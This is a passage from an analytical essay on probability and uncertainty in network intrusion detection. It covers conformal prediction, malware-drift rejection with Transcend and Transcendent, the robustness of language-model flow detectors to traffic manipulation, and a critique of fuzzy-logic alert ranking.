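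3. Compute the nonconformity score of each calibration flow with its true label, and sort the results.
4. For an error rate $\alpha$, take the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.
5. For a new flow, output every label whose nonconformity score is at most $\hat q$.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 flows and the error rate is 10%. Then $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.60, a label enters the set when its softmax score is at least 0.40.

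| Benign | Denial of service | Port scan | Label set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 | Denial of service |
| 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | Benign, denial of service |
| 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | Empty |

With a worse detector, the 90th smallest score might be 0.90. The first flow's set would then include "benign" as well, because 0.114 is above the new limit of 0.10.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the data carries no information. If the 99 calibration flows and the new flow are exchangeable, the new flow is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all their scores are sorted. Its true label is missing from the set only if its score is higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, which puts it among the ten highest of all 100. The probability of that is 10 in 100, so the set contains the true label with a probability of 90%. Ties can only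 raise this figure. Without ties, the same argument gives, for any $n$ and $\alpha$,

$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\text{true label in set}) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so it doesn't require knowing the distribution of the traffic or assuming that the softmax scores are probabilities. Conformal prediction is therefore an obvious response to doubts that precise probabilities are available.

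A bad detector still satisfies the guarantee, but its sets are larger. If the scores for three classes were random noise, each label would appear in 90% of the sets, so each flow would get 2.7 labels on average. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore stress that the choice of score largely determines whether the sets are useful.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. If flows are independent, the long-run coverage of a threshold computed from 99 calibration cases has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a team could easily end up with 87%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

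### Average coverage and rare attacks

On a network where 2 flows in 100,000 are malicious, a detector that outputs the set {benign} for every flow covers the true label 99.998% of the time. A 99% coverage guarantee can hold even when the detector misses every attack, because the guarantee averages over all traffic and does not limit the error rate on attacks alone.

Conformal prediction can also return too many empty sets when the detector is very accurate. Unless many scores are tied, coverage cannot be much higher than the chosen 99%. Even if the detector's top label is right for 99.998% of flows, the prediction sets must therefore leave out the true label for about 1% of them, almost always because the set is empty. On a network with a million flows a day, that is about 10,000 empty sets, far too many for a team that sends each one to an analyst. Choosing an error rate of 0.02% would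 reduce the number to about 200, but it requires at least 4,999 calibration flows.

One way to protect rare classes is to calculate a separate threshold for each class from that class's calibration examples. The proof then applies within each class, if it has enough examples. For a 1% error rate, a class with 99 examples has $k = 99$, so its threshold is the largest of its scores. With 98 examples, $k$ is still 99 after rounding up, but there is no 99th score. The guarantee can then be kept only by putting the label in every set, which makes the label useless. The 44 worm examples in the UNSW-NB15 test file could support an error rate as low as 1 in 45, or 2.2%, but not 1%. On a live network, most kinds of attack are too rare to supply 99 examples.

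Axelsson's base-rate problem remains even with enough examples. Among a million flows with 20 attacks, 99% coverage of benign traffic allows about 10,000 benign flows to get prediction sets that omit "benign". If all of those sets were {attack}, at most 0.2% of the {attack} sets (20 of 10,020) would belong to real attacks.

The guarantee's second requirement is that every new example belongs to one of the classes in the training data. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) call this the closed-world assumption in *Transcending Transcend*. An attack from an unseen class has no correct label on the detector's list, so no prediction set can cover it. An empty set would be a useful warning, but if the detector gives the attack a benign score of 0.99, the method returns {benign}.

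### Rejecting malware that has drifted

The same calculations can be useful even when the assumptions fail. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) uses them to compare new programs with those in the training data and warn that a classifier is ageing before its decisions become consistently poor. The paper demonstrates this on Android and Windows malware.

The system takes the classifier's label and checks it with a p-value, called its credibility. This is the share of calibration examples in the predicted class that are at least as nonconforming as the new program. If 3 of 100 are, the credibility is 0.03. The system rejects the label when its credibility is below a threshold for that class, and an analyst can then examine the program.

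Barbero and colleagues treat low credibility as a sign of drift because it should be rare when the data are exchangeable and the class is known. If the highest p-value for any class is 0.03, for example, a conformal predictor would return an empty set at any error rate above 3%. High credibility shows that the program resembles the predicted class, but it is weaker evidence that the label is right, because new malware that looks like a harmless app can also have a high p-value.

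They also criticised Transcend's evaluation, which had created artificial drift by joining two collections of Android apps. The KL divergence between training and test malware was 697, compared with an average of 190 in their own collection, so drift would have been easier to detect. The original method was also slow. It retrained the classifier once for every training example, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on their data.

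Their replacement, Transcendent, offers faster versions. One holds out a single calibration set, as in split conformal prediction, and took 11.5 hours. Another repeats this with ten different held-out parts, accepts a label if most of the ten resulting models accept it, and took about 36 hours.

Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent on about 259,000 Android apps, using those from 2014 for training and those from the next four years for testing. Without rejection, the classifier's F1 score averaged 0.48 over the 48 test months, compared with 0.95 for the labels that the ten-part version accepted. Rejecting apps by the classifier's own probabilities raised the average only from 0.46 to 0.53. They had set the thresholds to reject less than 15% of apps, but the rejection rate rose over the years as the apps changed.

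For the single-set version, the F1 score of the rejected labels was zero in every month. This shows that the classifier would have missed all the rejected malware, but it could still have labeled many of the rejected harmless apps correctly, because F1 ignores those labels. The score therefore doesn't support Barbero and colleagues' conclusion that all of the rejected labels would have been wrong.

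They also compared Transcendent with an earlier method, CP-Reject, which applies conformal prediction directly and so relies on exchangeability. CP-Reject could not tell drifting Android apps from familiar ones but did much better on PDF files, whose features changed little. This supports the idea that broken exchangeability caused its failure on the Android apps, although CP-Reject used a different classifier from Transcendent on that data.

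Herzog and colleagues later tested four Transcendent configurations in a 30-month study of Android malware, with less favourable results. Rejecting apps by credibility raised F1 on the remaining apps by 6 to 7 percentage points, more than any other method, whereas 9 of the study's 16 scoring methods lowered it. But the highest F1 after rejection was 45%, and the underlying classifiers deteriorated about as fast as without Transcendent.

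Credibility also became worse at identifying mistakes. With one neural network, credibility's area under the ROC curve for separating wrong labels from right ones fell from 0.71 in the first six months to 0.61 in the last six. The area for the network's ordinary confidence score fell less, from 0.72 to 0.65. Herzog and colleagues set the thresholds by analyst workload instead of using Transcendent's own search, so these results apply to the credibility score and not to Transcendent as a whole.

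Researchers continue to build on the method. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* uses the uncertainty of an ensemble of neural networks as the nonconformity score. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) still cites Transcend and Transcendent as the main examples of frameworks that withhold doubtful labels under drift.

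In *FIRCE*, Barrett, Li and colleagues (2026) applied Transcendent's methods to network traffic. They recorded the traffic of ten internet-connected household devices under several kinds of flooding attack, trained a detector on the recordings, and tested it on later recordings that also included another kind of flood. When too many flows had low credibility, the system retrained the detector on recent labelled traffic. Every version of the method achieved an F1 above 0.999.

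These results do not show that the drift detection helped. The single-set version never triggered retraining and still reached an F1 of 0.9999, so the new flood evidently did not harm the detector's performance. With the detector trained on UNSW-NB15 instead, the version that never retrained had an F1 of 0.993, higher than the 0.986 of a version that recalibrated seven times.

Barrett and colleagues also propose a faster version, which trains one model on all the data and calculates the calibration scores on the same data. A model usually fits its training flows better than new ones, so the calibration scores and the scores on new flows are not exchangeable, and the conformal guarantee no longer applies. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks they studied were mostly denial of service and that resistance to deliberate manipulation remains an open problem.

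### How a language model scores a flow

Some recent detectors are language models that read a flow record as text. A user can get a confidence estimate from the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), or by asking the model to state how confident it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the two estimates are not interchangeable, because either can be well calibrated when the other is not.

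Zhenpeng Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, uses token probabilities. The software places each candidate label after the description of the flow and adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives the label's tokens. If the total for label $y$ is $L_y$, the score is

$$p_y = \frac{e^{-L_y}}{\sum_k e^{-L_k}}$$

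This is softmax with $-L_y$ as the logit, and $1 - p_y$ serves as the nonconformity score.

Since $e^{-L_y}$ is the product of the token probabilities, the length of a label's name affects its score. Suppose one label is a single token with probability 0.30, and another is three tokens with probability 0.60 each. The products are 0.30 and 0.216, so the first label ranks higher. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) removes the effect of length by using the geometric mean, which is 0.30 for the first label and 0.60 for the second, so the order reverses. Li uses the products and the same list of labels throughout. The conformal guarantee holds with either formula, but the choice can change how large the sets are and which classes they cover well.

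Findings differ on how well calibrated such scores are in security work. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) tested whether models' confidence matched the security of the code they wrote. The ECE was between 0.25 and 0.48 for stated confidence and about 0.80 for token probabilities. *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026) reports a much lower ECE of 0.041 for a detector that measures confidence by the agreement between stages of its reasoning. The detector's wrong labels still had an average confidence of 0.73, compared with 0.91 for its correct ones, so reviewing only labels with confidence below 0.7 could miss many of the mistakes.

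### When an attacker changes the traffic

A sender controls some features of a flow, such as how many packets and bytes it sends. An attacker who changes these features makes new flows differ from the calibration flows, so the two sets are no longer exchangeable.

Li measured the effect with LLaMA3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on three public datasets. The target coverage was 95%, and each run used 300 calibration flows and 300 test flows. In every test flow, Li randomly changed features that the sender controls, within either a smaller or a larger limit, and adjusted related features to keep the record consistent.

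The table gives the share of sets that contained the true label, first for the smaller limit and then for the larger. The weighted method keeps the clean calibration flows but gives more weight to those that look like the altered traffic. The matched method applies the same kind of random alterations to the calibration flows.

| Dataset | Clean calibration | Weighted | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
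| HIKARI-2021 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.39 / 0.36 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.95 / 0.97 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.97 / 0.94 |

With clean calibration, coverage fell on all three datasets, to nearly zero on RT-IoT2022. Matching restores coverage because the altered calibration and test flows are exchangeable again, so the original proof applies. Weighting was unreliable, with three runs at the larger limit on RT-IoT2022 giving coverages of 0.16, 0.73 and 0.64. Li attributes this to a handful of calibration examples carrying almost all the weight, because so few clean flows resemble the altered ones.

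The restored coverage is of little use on two of the datasets. On CIC-IDS-2018, the matched sets averaged 4.2 of the five possible labels at the smaller limit and 4.5 at the larger. A team could get 95% coverage without any detector by listing all five labels for 95% of flows and none for the rest, which averages 4.75 labels per flow. On HIKARI-2021, most sets contained a single label.

The difference comes from how the model ranks the labels after the alterations. On HIKARI-2021, the true label still ranked first for more than 90% of flows and was always in the top two. It ranked first for about 31% of flows on CIC-IDS-2018 and 15% on RT-IoT2022, where a random guess among five labels would be right 20% of the time. A new threshold can enlarge the sets but cannot correct the ranking. Li found the same pattern with two other language models and with XGBoost, so it is not specific to language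 models.

Matched calibration also left some attack classes badly covered. Coverage was as low as 48% for exploitation attacks in HIKARI-2021 and 60% for credential theft in CIC-IDS-2018, although average coverage was close to 95%. Separate thresholds for each class raised these figures to 98% and 94%. The prediction sets grew noticeably on HIKARI-2021 but hardly changed on CIC-IDS-2018, where they were already large.

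Li's experiment alters all the traffic, but real attackers can alter only their own. On a network with 2 attacks per 100,000 flows, average coverage would stay near 95% even if coverage of the attacks fell to zero, so a team that monitors only the average would not notice the drop.

### An attacker who adapts

Matched calibration protects a detector only if the team can predict the alterations. Li therefore tested attackers who choose alterations for their effect rather than at random. In one test, the attacker used a separate XGBoost model to choose the most damaging of 20 candidate alterations for each flow. This changed between 66% and 72% of the language models' correct labels on CIC-IDS-2018, but coverage stayed close to 95%.

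When a stronger attacker could query the target model's scores and knew the true labels, coverage fell to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76% and 79% for another language model, Qwen3-8B, a loss of up to 19 percentage points. Few real attackers would have this much access, but the test may still underestimate the worst case, because the attacker did not know the conformal threshold or use the model's parameters.

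Li proves a general limit on how much coverage can be lost. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the score distributions of calibration flows and new flows, which is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions. Coverage is then at least $1 - \alpha - \delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.05, for example, a 95% guarantee falls to 90%.

The limit is hard to use in advance because a team doesn't know $\delta$ for a future attacker. After an attack, the observed coverage gives only a lower bound on $\delta$. If coverage is 76% when the target is 95%, $\delta$ was at least 0.19. But $\delta$ can be large even when coverage stays at 95%, and another attack could reduce coverage further.

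### Features outside the attacker's reach

Li's second defence removes the features that the attacker can change, along with any that the software calculates from them. If the attacker controls the packet count, for example, the packet rate must be removed too, because it is the count divided by the duration. Changing the removed features cannot affect the model's scores or label sets, so coverage is the same with or without an attack, however much the attacker knows about the model.

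Li identified the calculated features by randomly altering the controllable ones several times, and removed everything else that changed. On RT-IoT2022 this left five features: the flow's duration and four measures of the traffic coming back to the sender. Li then trained separate models on different sets of features and attacked each with the strong method that queries the model's scores.

| Features and model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack |
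|---|---|---|
| All features, three language models | 0.994–0.996 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Controllable features removed, LLaMA3-8B | 0.942 | 0.932 |
| Calculated features removed too, three language models | 0.857–0.922 | 0.857–0.922 |

Coverage under attack fell to between 0 and 0.6% with all the features but didn't change with the five remaining features. Using only those five lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points, and the average set grew to between 1.10 and 1.44 labels.

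In 180 attempts, the attack never changed the text that the five-feature models received. This confirms that Li's software works as intended, but it is little evidence about real attackers, because the simulated one was not allowed to alter those five features. A real attacker might be able to change them. A client that sends more requests usually gets more replies, and a patient attacker can make an exchange last longer. Li lists durations among the examples of features that a sender can control. The guarantee is exact only for an attacker who cannot affect the chosen features, directly or indirectly.

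Removing only the controllable features may be the better compromise. It lowered LLaMA3-8B's accuracy by about 5 points instead of 14, and the attack reduced coverage by only 0.5 to 1 point. Under attack, this model was right 93% of the time, compared with 86% for the five-feature version. But Li tested this option with only one language model and one dataset, and a different attack might exploit the calculated features more effectively.

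The models with all the features also show that an accurate detector can produce empty sets. On unaltered traffic they were right more than 99% of the time, but their sets contained an average of only 0.94 to 0.96 labels. At least 4% of the sets must therefore have been empty, and Li would send all of these to an analyst.

### Attacks on other confidence scores

Attackers can target calibration and uncertainty estimates as well as conformal sets. Obadinma (2024, *Calibration Attacks*) studied small input changes that make a classifier's confidence too high, too low or generally unreliable without changing the labels it predicts. The attacks worked on convolutional and attention-based networks and needed few queries. Existing defences and new ones designed against these attacks gave only limited protection.

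If a detector used such scores to decide which flows analysts review, lower confidence on harmless flows would fill the queue and take up the analysts' time, while higher confidence on a missed attack would keep it out of the queue. A team that monitors only accuracy would see no change, because the labels stay the same.

Making a classifier's labels robust does not solve this problem. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) argues that defences that protect accuracy leave calibration vulnerable to attack, and that an attacker could spoil the calibration measurements operators monitor, forcing them to take a working system out of service.

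Much less is known about attacks on Bayesian uncertainty. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) notes that almost all previous work on uncertainty attacks concerned aleatoric uncertainty from ordinary networks, and it identifies only one earlier study of epistemic uncertainty under attack, by the same researchers. We therefore cannot assume that the spread of a Bayesian detector's predictions remains a reliable measure of uncertainty when an attacker manipulates the input.

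A language model's stated confidence is also vulnerable to attack. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that this confidence usually correlated weakly or even negatively with the model's token probabilities, and that attacks made the match worse in most cases. Because the two often disagree without any attack, comparing them would be a poor way to detect manipulation.

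## The objection that precise probabilities are not available

New attacks and deliberate manipulation can make a detector's probabilities wrong. Some researchers conclude that probability is unsuitable. Moran, who ranks alerts with fuzzy logic, writes that probabilistic frameworks "require precise probability distributions, which may not be available in practice", but that fuzzy logic can work with incomplete data and expert judgement.

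This objection predates Moran's paper. *Hybrid Intrusion Detection and Prediction multiAgent System HIDPAS* (2009) warns that using a single probability distribution to express a lack of knowledge assumes too much and may be partly arbitrary. *Inter-Domain Fusion for Enhanced Intrusion Detection in Power Systems* (2021) also argues that traditional probability theory cannot combine some kinds of evidence without assumptions about distributions.

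Moran does not spell out the argument, but it needs three premises:

1. Probabilistic methods need exact probability distributions.
2. Intrusion detection rarely supplies them.
3. Another formalism, such as fuzzy logic, does the same job without them.

The third premise is easy to overlook, but if it is false, a team has no reason to switch methods, even when the first two are true.

### What each method needs

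Just before stating the objection, Moran cites the Bayesian networks of Wong and colleagues and the calibration study by Guo and colleagues. A security team would need very different things to use these two methods.

| Method | What the team supplies | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature or Platt scaling | Labelled flows | Live traffic resembles the labelled flows |
| Isotonic regression | Labelled flows | The same, and the chance of an attack never falls as the score rises |
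| Base-rate correction | The old and new base rates | Traffic within each class has not changed |
| Bayesian neural network | Labelled flows, a prior and a likelihood | The prior and likelihood suit the problem |
| Conformal prediction | Labelled flows | Old and new flows are exchangeable |

Only the Bayesian network needs a full probability distribution specified in advance, so the first premise is false for calibration and conformal prediction. Those two methods can still fail, but they do so because the labelled flows no longer resemble live traffic.

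Even for a Bayesian network, the HIDPAS paper's word, "arbitrary", describes the problem better than Moran's "not available". A researcher can always write down a Gaussian prior in one line of code, but another researcher could write down a different one with as much justification. D'Angelo and Henning found that two such priors gave vastly different uncertainties away from the training data.

### Precise numbers without frequencies

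An "exact" distribution might instead mean one that matches known frequencies, such as the share of past alerts that turned out to be real. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti denied that probabilities need any such record. *The Inference Framework* (2022) quotes his 1970 slogan, "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". He meant that a probability expresses how a person would bet, given what they know, and is not a property of the world.

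Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, measures a belief by comparing it with a draw from an urn. Suppose an analyst can choose between winning a prize if a certain alert proves real and winning it if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If the analyst has no preference when three of the balls are red, the analyst's probability that the alert is real is 0.03, a precise number that doesn't depend on a count of past alerts.

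Beliefs of this kind still have to obey the rules of probability, and de Finetti's best-known argument for this uses bets. Suppose the analyst gives an alert a 0.3 chance of being a port scan, a 0.3 chance of being a flood and a 0.5 chance of being one or the other. A ticket that pays 1 unit if the alert is a port scan is then worth 0.3 units to the analyst. A colleague sells the analyst one ticket on the scan and one on the flood, for 0.6 units in total, and buys a ticket on "scan or flood" from the analyst for 0.5. The payouts cancel whatever the alert turns out to be, so the analyst loses 0.1 units.

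A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Only someone whose betting odds follow the rules of probability is safe from one. Fuzzy logic often gives "scan or flood" the larger of the values for "scan" and "flood", here 0.3, which would triple the analyst's loss. Lindley rejects rules built on maxima and minima for this sort of reason.

De Finetti also used penalties. Suppose the analyst's penalty on each alert is the Brier score. An analyst who gives 0.3 to "attack" and 0.5 to "no attack" gets a penalty of 0.74 if there is an attack and 0.34 if there isn't. Raising both numbers by 0.1, so that they add to one, lowers the penalty by 0.02 in either case. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and the American statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 reached the same rules from assumptions about how a reasonable person makes decisions.

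These arguments show that a lack of frequencies does not rule out precise probabilities, but they do little to establish whether those probabilities are accurate. An analyst who gives every alert a probability of 0.03 is safe from a Dutch book but may be wrong about most of them. Lindley claims only that measuring uncertainty makes sense, not that it is easy. He compares uncertainty to the distance to the moon, which exists whether or not someone knows how to measure it. Moran's complaint is about practice, so this reply answers it only in part.

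*Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) compares an expert system to a consultant whose judgements the user may adopt or reject. By that standard, a softmax score of 0.844 becomes a subjective probability only when someone is prepared to act on those odds.

The usual objection to subjective probability is that people can believe whatever they like. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) answers with de Finetti's theorem about exchangeability. If a person regards the order of an endless series of events as irrelevant, their beliefs are equivalent to treating the events as independent, with the same fixed but unknown chance, and having a probability distribution over that chance. Observed frequencies can then correct the person's initial opinion.

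Suppose two analysts disagree about how often a new detection rule's alerts are real. One starts out as if 1 of 10 earlier alerts had been real, and the other as if 5 of 10 had been. They then review 200 alerts, of which 20 are real. The first analyst's estimate stays at 10% (21 of 210), while the second's falls from 50% to about 12% (25 of 210). Lindley argues that what scientists call objectivity is this kind of consensus.

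### Attacks without a record

With no alerts to review, the two analysts stay at 10% and 50%. The second premise is therefore strongest for an attack that nobody has seen before.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) uses "risk" for situations in which the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases is known, as in insurance. He uses "uncertainty" for those in which no such group can be formed, usually because the situation is nearly unique. Port scans on a well-monitored network involve risk in this sense, whereas the first appearance of a new attack technique involves uncertainty.

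Knight conceded more to the other side than people who cite him tend to mention. He wrote that the distinction makes no difference to conduct when only a single case is at stake, because people express their opinion as a probability anyway. He also thought that grouping one person's judgements could reveal some regularity even when the cases are all different. A security team could therefore collect every alert that an analyst had called "2% likely to be a new kind of attack" and check, years later, how many were, though this would miss any attacks that nobody ever discovered.

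Later economists disagreed about whether the distinction holds. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) cites LeRoy and Singell, who read uncertainty as meaning only that no objective, publicly verifiable distribution exists. A Bayesian can accept that and still assign a personal probability. According to SUERF's *Radical Uncertainty*, Milton Friedman went further and rejected the distinction. It traces his position to his work with Savage, which derived subjective probabilities from premises they took to define rationality.

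Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a more practical case in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which Moran also cites. They argued that machine learning is much better at recognising activity similar to past examples than at finding new kinds of activity. A spam filter can learn from plenty of both spam and ordinary mail, but a system meant to find novel attacks has examples only of ordinary traffic. This problem seems to remain, although detectors have changed a great deal since 2010. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, 2022) still treated it as a subject for research, and in 2026 a tree-based classifier missed almost all of the port scans.

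This is a strong argument against trusting a detector's probabilities for new attacks, but it does not support using fuzzy logic instead, because a fuzzy system has no examples of those attacks either.

Unknown base rates are easier to deal with. Suppose a team thinks the share of flows that are malicious is equally likely to be 2 in 100,000 or 2 in 10,000. For the detector in the earlier base-rate example, the chance that an alert is real is 1.9% at the lower base rate and 16.5% at the higher. A Bayesian averages the two base rates before applying Bayes' theorem, which gives a 9.8% chance that an alert is real.

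That average may be enough to act on. With the costs used earlier, 10 units for a miss and 0.2 for a review, the team should review the alert. If the lower base rate is correct, reviewing the alert costs only 0.006 units more than ignoring it. Precision matters when the plausible values lead to very different decisions with very different costs, and a team can check this with its own figures.

Precise probabilities are even harder to obtain when attackers adapt. If intruders learn that a company blocks every flow above a score of 0.8, they will try to stay below it, so the chance that a flow scoring 0.75 is an attack depends on the company's own policy. A Bayesian can model this reaction and condition on the policy, but the model then needs assumptions about what attackers want and know, which are as hard to justify as the original distribution. Attackers also learn from earlier failures,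 which breaks exchangeability, so de Finetti's theorem no longer guarantees that the two analysts will come to agree.

Another difficulty is settling the bets. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) explains that, for de Finetti, probabilities ultimately concern only observable events, because nobody can settle a bet on anything else. If no one ever finds out whether a flow was part of a break-in, a bet on it is never settled. A distribution over a neural network's weights is even further from anything observable. On this strict view, the only sensible way to judge a prior over weights is by its predictions about flows whose labels people eventually learn.

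### Whether belief itself should be precise

Walley objects to the betting argument's assumption that a person has one price for each ticket and would buy or sell at that price. This objection is more basic than a shortage of data. He calls the assumption the "Bayesian dogma of precision" and finds none of the arguments for it compelling. He asks what precise probability you should give to drawing a red ball first from an urn of coloured balls when you have been told nothing about the colours.

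One of his examples is a football match. A user judges that the home team probably won't win, that a win is more likely than a draw, and that a draw is more likely than a loss. Many distributions fit these judgements, so a Bayesian system has to use one of them. Maximum entropy, a popular method, selects the most evenly spread distribution that fits, which gives each result a probability of one third. It would give the same distribution without any of the user's judgements. An analyst who says that a strange connection is probably harmless, and more likely to be a misconfigured device than a break-in, would run into the same problem.

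Lindley replies that a probability already carries information about its own precision. Suppose two analysts both give a probability of 0.5 that the next alert from some rule is real. The first has seen no alerts from the rule, and the second has reviewed about 1,000, half of them real. After one more real alert, the first analyst's estimate might jump to 0.67, while the second's barely moves from 0.50. Lindley adds that he has never seen a real case in which ordinary probability was inadequate and using upper and lower values solved the problem. He also doubts that complete ignorance occurs in practice, and challenges anyone to name a real quantity about which they know nothing.

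Lindley is right that few people in security are completely ignorant. Anyone who runs a network knows that attacks make up far less than half its traffic. But his reply to Walley doesn't solve the problem, because the first analyst's jump to 0.67 depends on an exact distribution over the rule's success rate, and someone with no record to go on has to choose that too. An equally reasonable distribution would give 0.55. Walley's criticism still holds when there is very little evidence, and an interval may describe such cases more faithfully than a single number does. With a few hundred reviewed alerts, the choice of distribution makes little difference.

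### The numbers in Moran's ranking

The third premise is that some other formalism avoids the need for precise distributions. Moran's method is a useful test of this premise because the paper gives every formula.

A fuzzy set lets things belong to it by degree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Moran represents each alert as a bell-shaped curve over possible severities, with a centre $c$, a spread $\sigma$ and a height $h$, which is the curve's peak. A height below 1 makes the fuzzy set "subnormal" and stands for a detector that is only partly reliable. The degree to which severity $x$ belongs to the alert is

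$$\mu(x) = h\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x-c}{\sigma}\right)^2\right)$$

The three values come from the following steps:

1. The centre is the attack type's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10, multiplied by a factor for the target. The factor runs from 0.2 for an isolated test machine to 1 for critical infrastructure.
2. The spread is the centre multiplied by an uncertainty factor of 0.1 for well-known attacks, 0.2 for moderately known ones, 0.35 for emerging ones and 0.5 for novel ones.
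3. The height is the smaller of two numbers. One is the detector's probability that the alert is an attack. The other reflects the detector's F1 score for that type of attack on validation data and is set to 0.5 if there is no record.

The alert's place in the queue then depends on

$$R = c + \kappa\,\sigma\,\log_{10} h$$

where $\kappa$ is a setting for the organisation's attitude to risk, normally 1. Because $h$ is never above 1, its logarithm is never positive, and the second term can only lower the score. Here are two invented alerts, one novel and one familiar, with $\kappa = 1$:

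| Alert | Severity | Spread | Height | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel attack | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 6.80 |
| Familiar attack | 7 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 6.98 |

The familiar attack goes first, although it is less severe. That order depends on values nobody has measured. Classing the other attack as "emerging" instead of "novel" would raise its score to 7.16 and reverse the order. A default height of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would also reverse it.

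The method also uses a calibrated probability. In the main experiments, the detector's probability comes from a logistic regression, and Moran corrects it with Platt scaling on labelled validation data. The F1 scores also require labelled data. The third premise is therefore false for Moran's method, because the method needs everything that calibration needs, plus several numbers chosen by hand.

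Expert judgement is a legitimate input, and Moran is open about where it enters. But a Bayesian can use it too, and a subjective probability is easier to check than a hand-set height. If an analyst gives each alert in a group a probability of 0.5 and only a tenth of them prove real, the probability was badly off. It is hard to say what observation would show that a height of 0.5 was wrong. Walley regards a clear interpretation as the most basic requirement for any measure of uncertainty, because without one people cannot assess the numbers or justify the rules for combining them. He finds the rules in much of the fuzzy-logic literature "quite arbitrary".

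Moran calculates the height from F1 and describes it as the reliability of the detection method, but F1 also falls when a detector misses attacks, which has no bearing on whether the alerts it does raise are real. Campos's XGBoost detector caught only 24% of attacks on the 2018 data, yet 99.6% of its alerts were correct. Its F1 score was about 0.39, which Moran's formula would convert to a height of 0.40. An analyst who took that height as the reliability of the alerts would greatly underestimate it.

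Another problem is that the system has to identify an attack as novel before it can apply the default of 0.5. If an ordinary classifier labels a new attack as a port scan, the alert gets the severity, spread and height of a port scan. The claim that the framework "naturally handles novel attacks" therefore holds only if something else has already detected that the attack is novel.

Even the direction of the penalty is open to dispute. Moran's formula was designed for benefits, where a cautious person prefers a certain gain to an uncertain one of the same average size. Penalizing uncertainty makes sense if the team mainly fears wasting time on false alarms. But an attack is a loss, and cautious people usually pay more to avoid a loss of uncertain size, which is why they buy insurance. A team that fears a catastrophic break-in might reasonably want uncertainty about severity to move an alert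 up the queue.

Evidence theory, another alternative to probability, has similar needs. Debatty and Dricot (2021), in *Efficient Intrusion Detection Using Evidence Theory*, note that researchers often build belief functions from probability densities, typically Gaussian ones, and that producing the numbers remains a challenge. Shafer (1987), who helped to found the theory, warned in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* that even belief functions need more structure than systems of simple rules provide.

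### How well the fuzzy ranking works

The ranking could be useful even if the argument for it is weak. Moran tested it on CIC-IDS2017 against three simpler rankings: severity alone, the detector's probability alone, and an equally weighted sum of the two. The test used a strong detector given all the features and a deliberately degraded one given only features related to TCP flags, the control bits in a packet header. The degraded detector caught about 11% of attacks in the validation data.

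The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the top of the queue is in the best possible order.

| Ranking | Full detector, top 10 | Full detector, top 500 | Degraded detector, top 10 | Degraded detector, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | 0.9534 | 0.9970 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Probability alone | 0.5858 | 0.5858 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| Weighted sum | 0.9534 | 0.9970 | 0.9842 | 0.8215 |
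| Moran's method | 1.0000 | 0.9974 | 1.0000 | 0.9963 |

Moran's main result is that, with the degraded detector, the fuzzy method scored 0.9963 and the weighted sum scored 0.8215. The fuzzy method clearly performs better than a fixed weighting when the probabilities become unreliable. However, ranking by severity alone, which ignores the detector's probability, scored a perfect 1.0000.

With the full detector, the fuzzy method did best on the top ten alerts. Moran tested for significance on the top 500 and found no reliable difference between the fuzzy method and severity alone (p = 0.16). In the same test, the weighted sum was slightly but significantly better than the fuzzy method, by 0.0022 (p = 0.026), although in the table the fuzzy method is 0.0004 ahead. The test resampled positions in the ranked lists rather than alerts, which may explain the contradiction.

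The fuzzy method's best results against severity came with an Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector whose scores are not probabilities. On the top ten alerts, the fuzzy method scored 1.0000 and severity alone scored 0.8689.

These figures need care because of how the scoring works. Each true attack has a relevance of $c\,(1-u)$, where $u$ is the same hand-set uncertainty factor that determines the spread, and each false alarm has a relevance of zero. An alert with relevance $v$ in position $i$ of the queue contributes

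$$\frac{2^{v}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

to the total, which Moran divides by the total for the ideal order.

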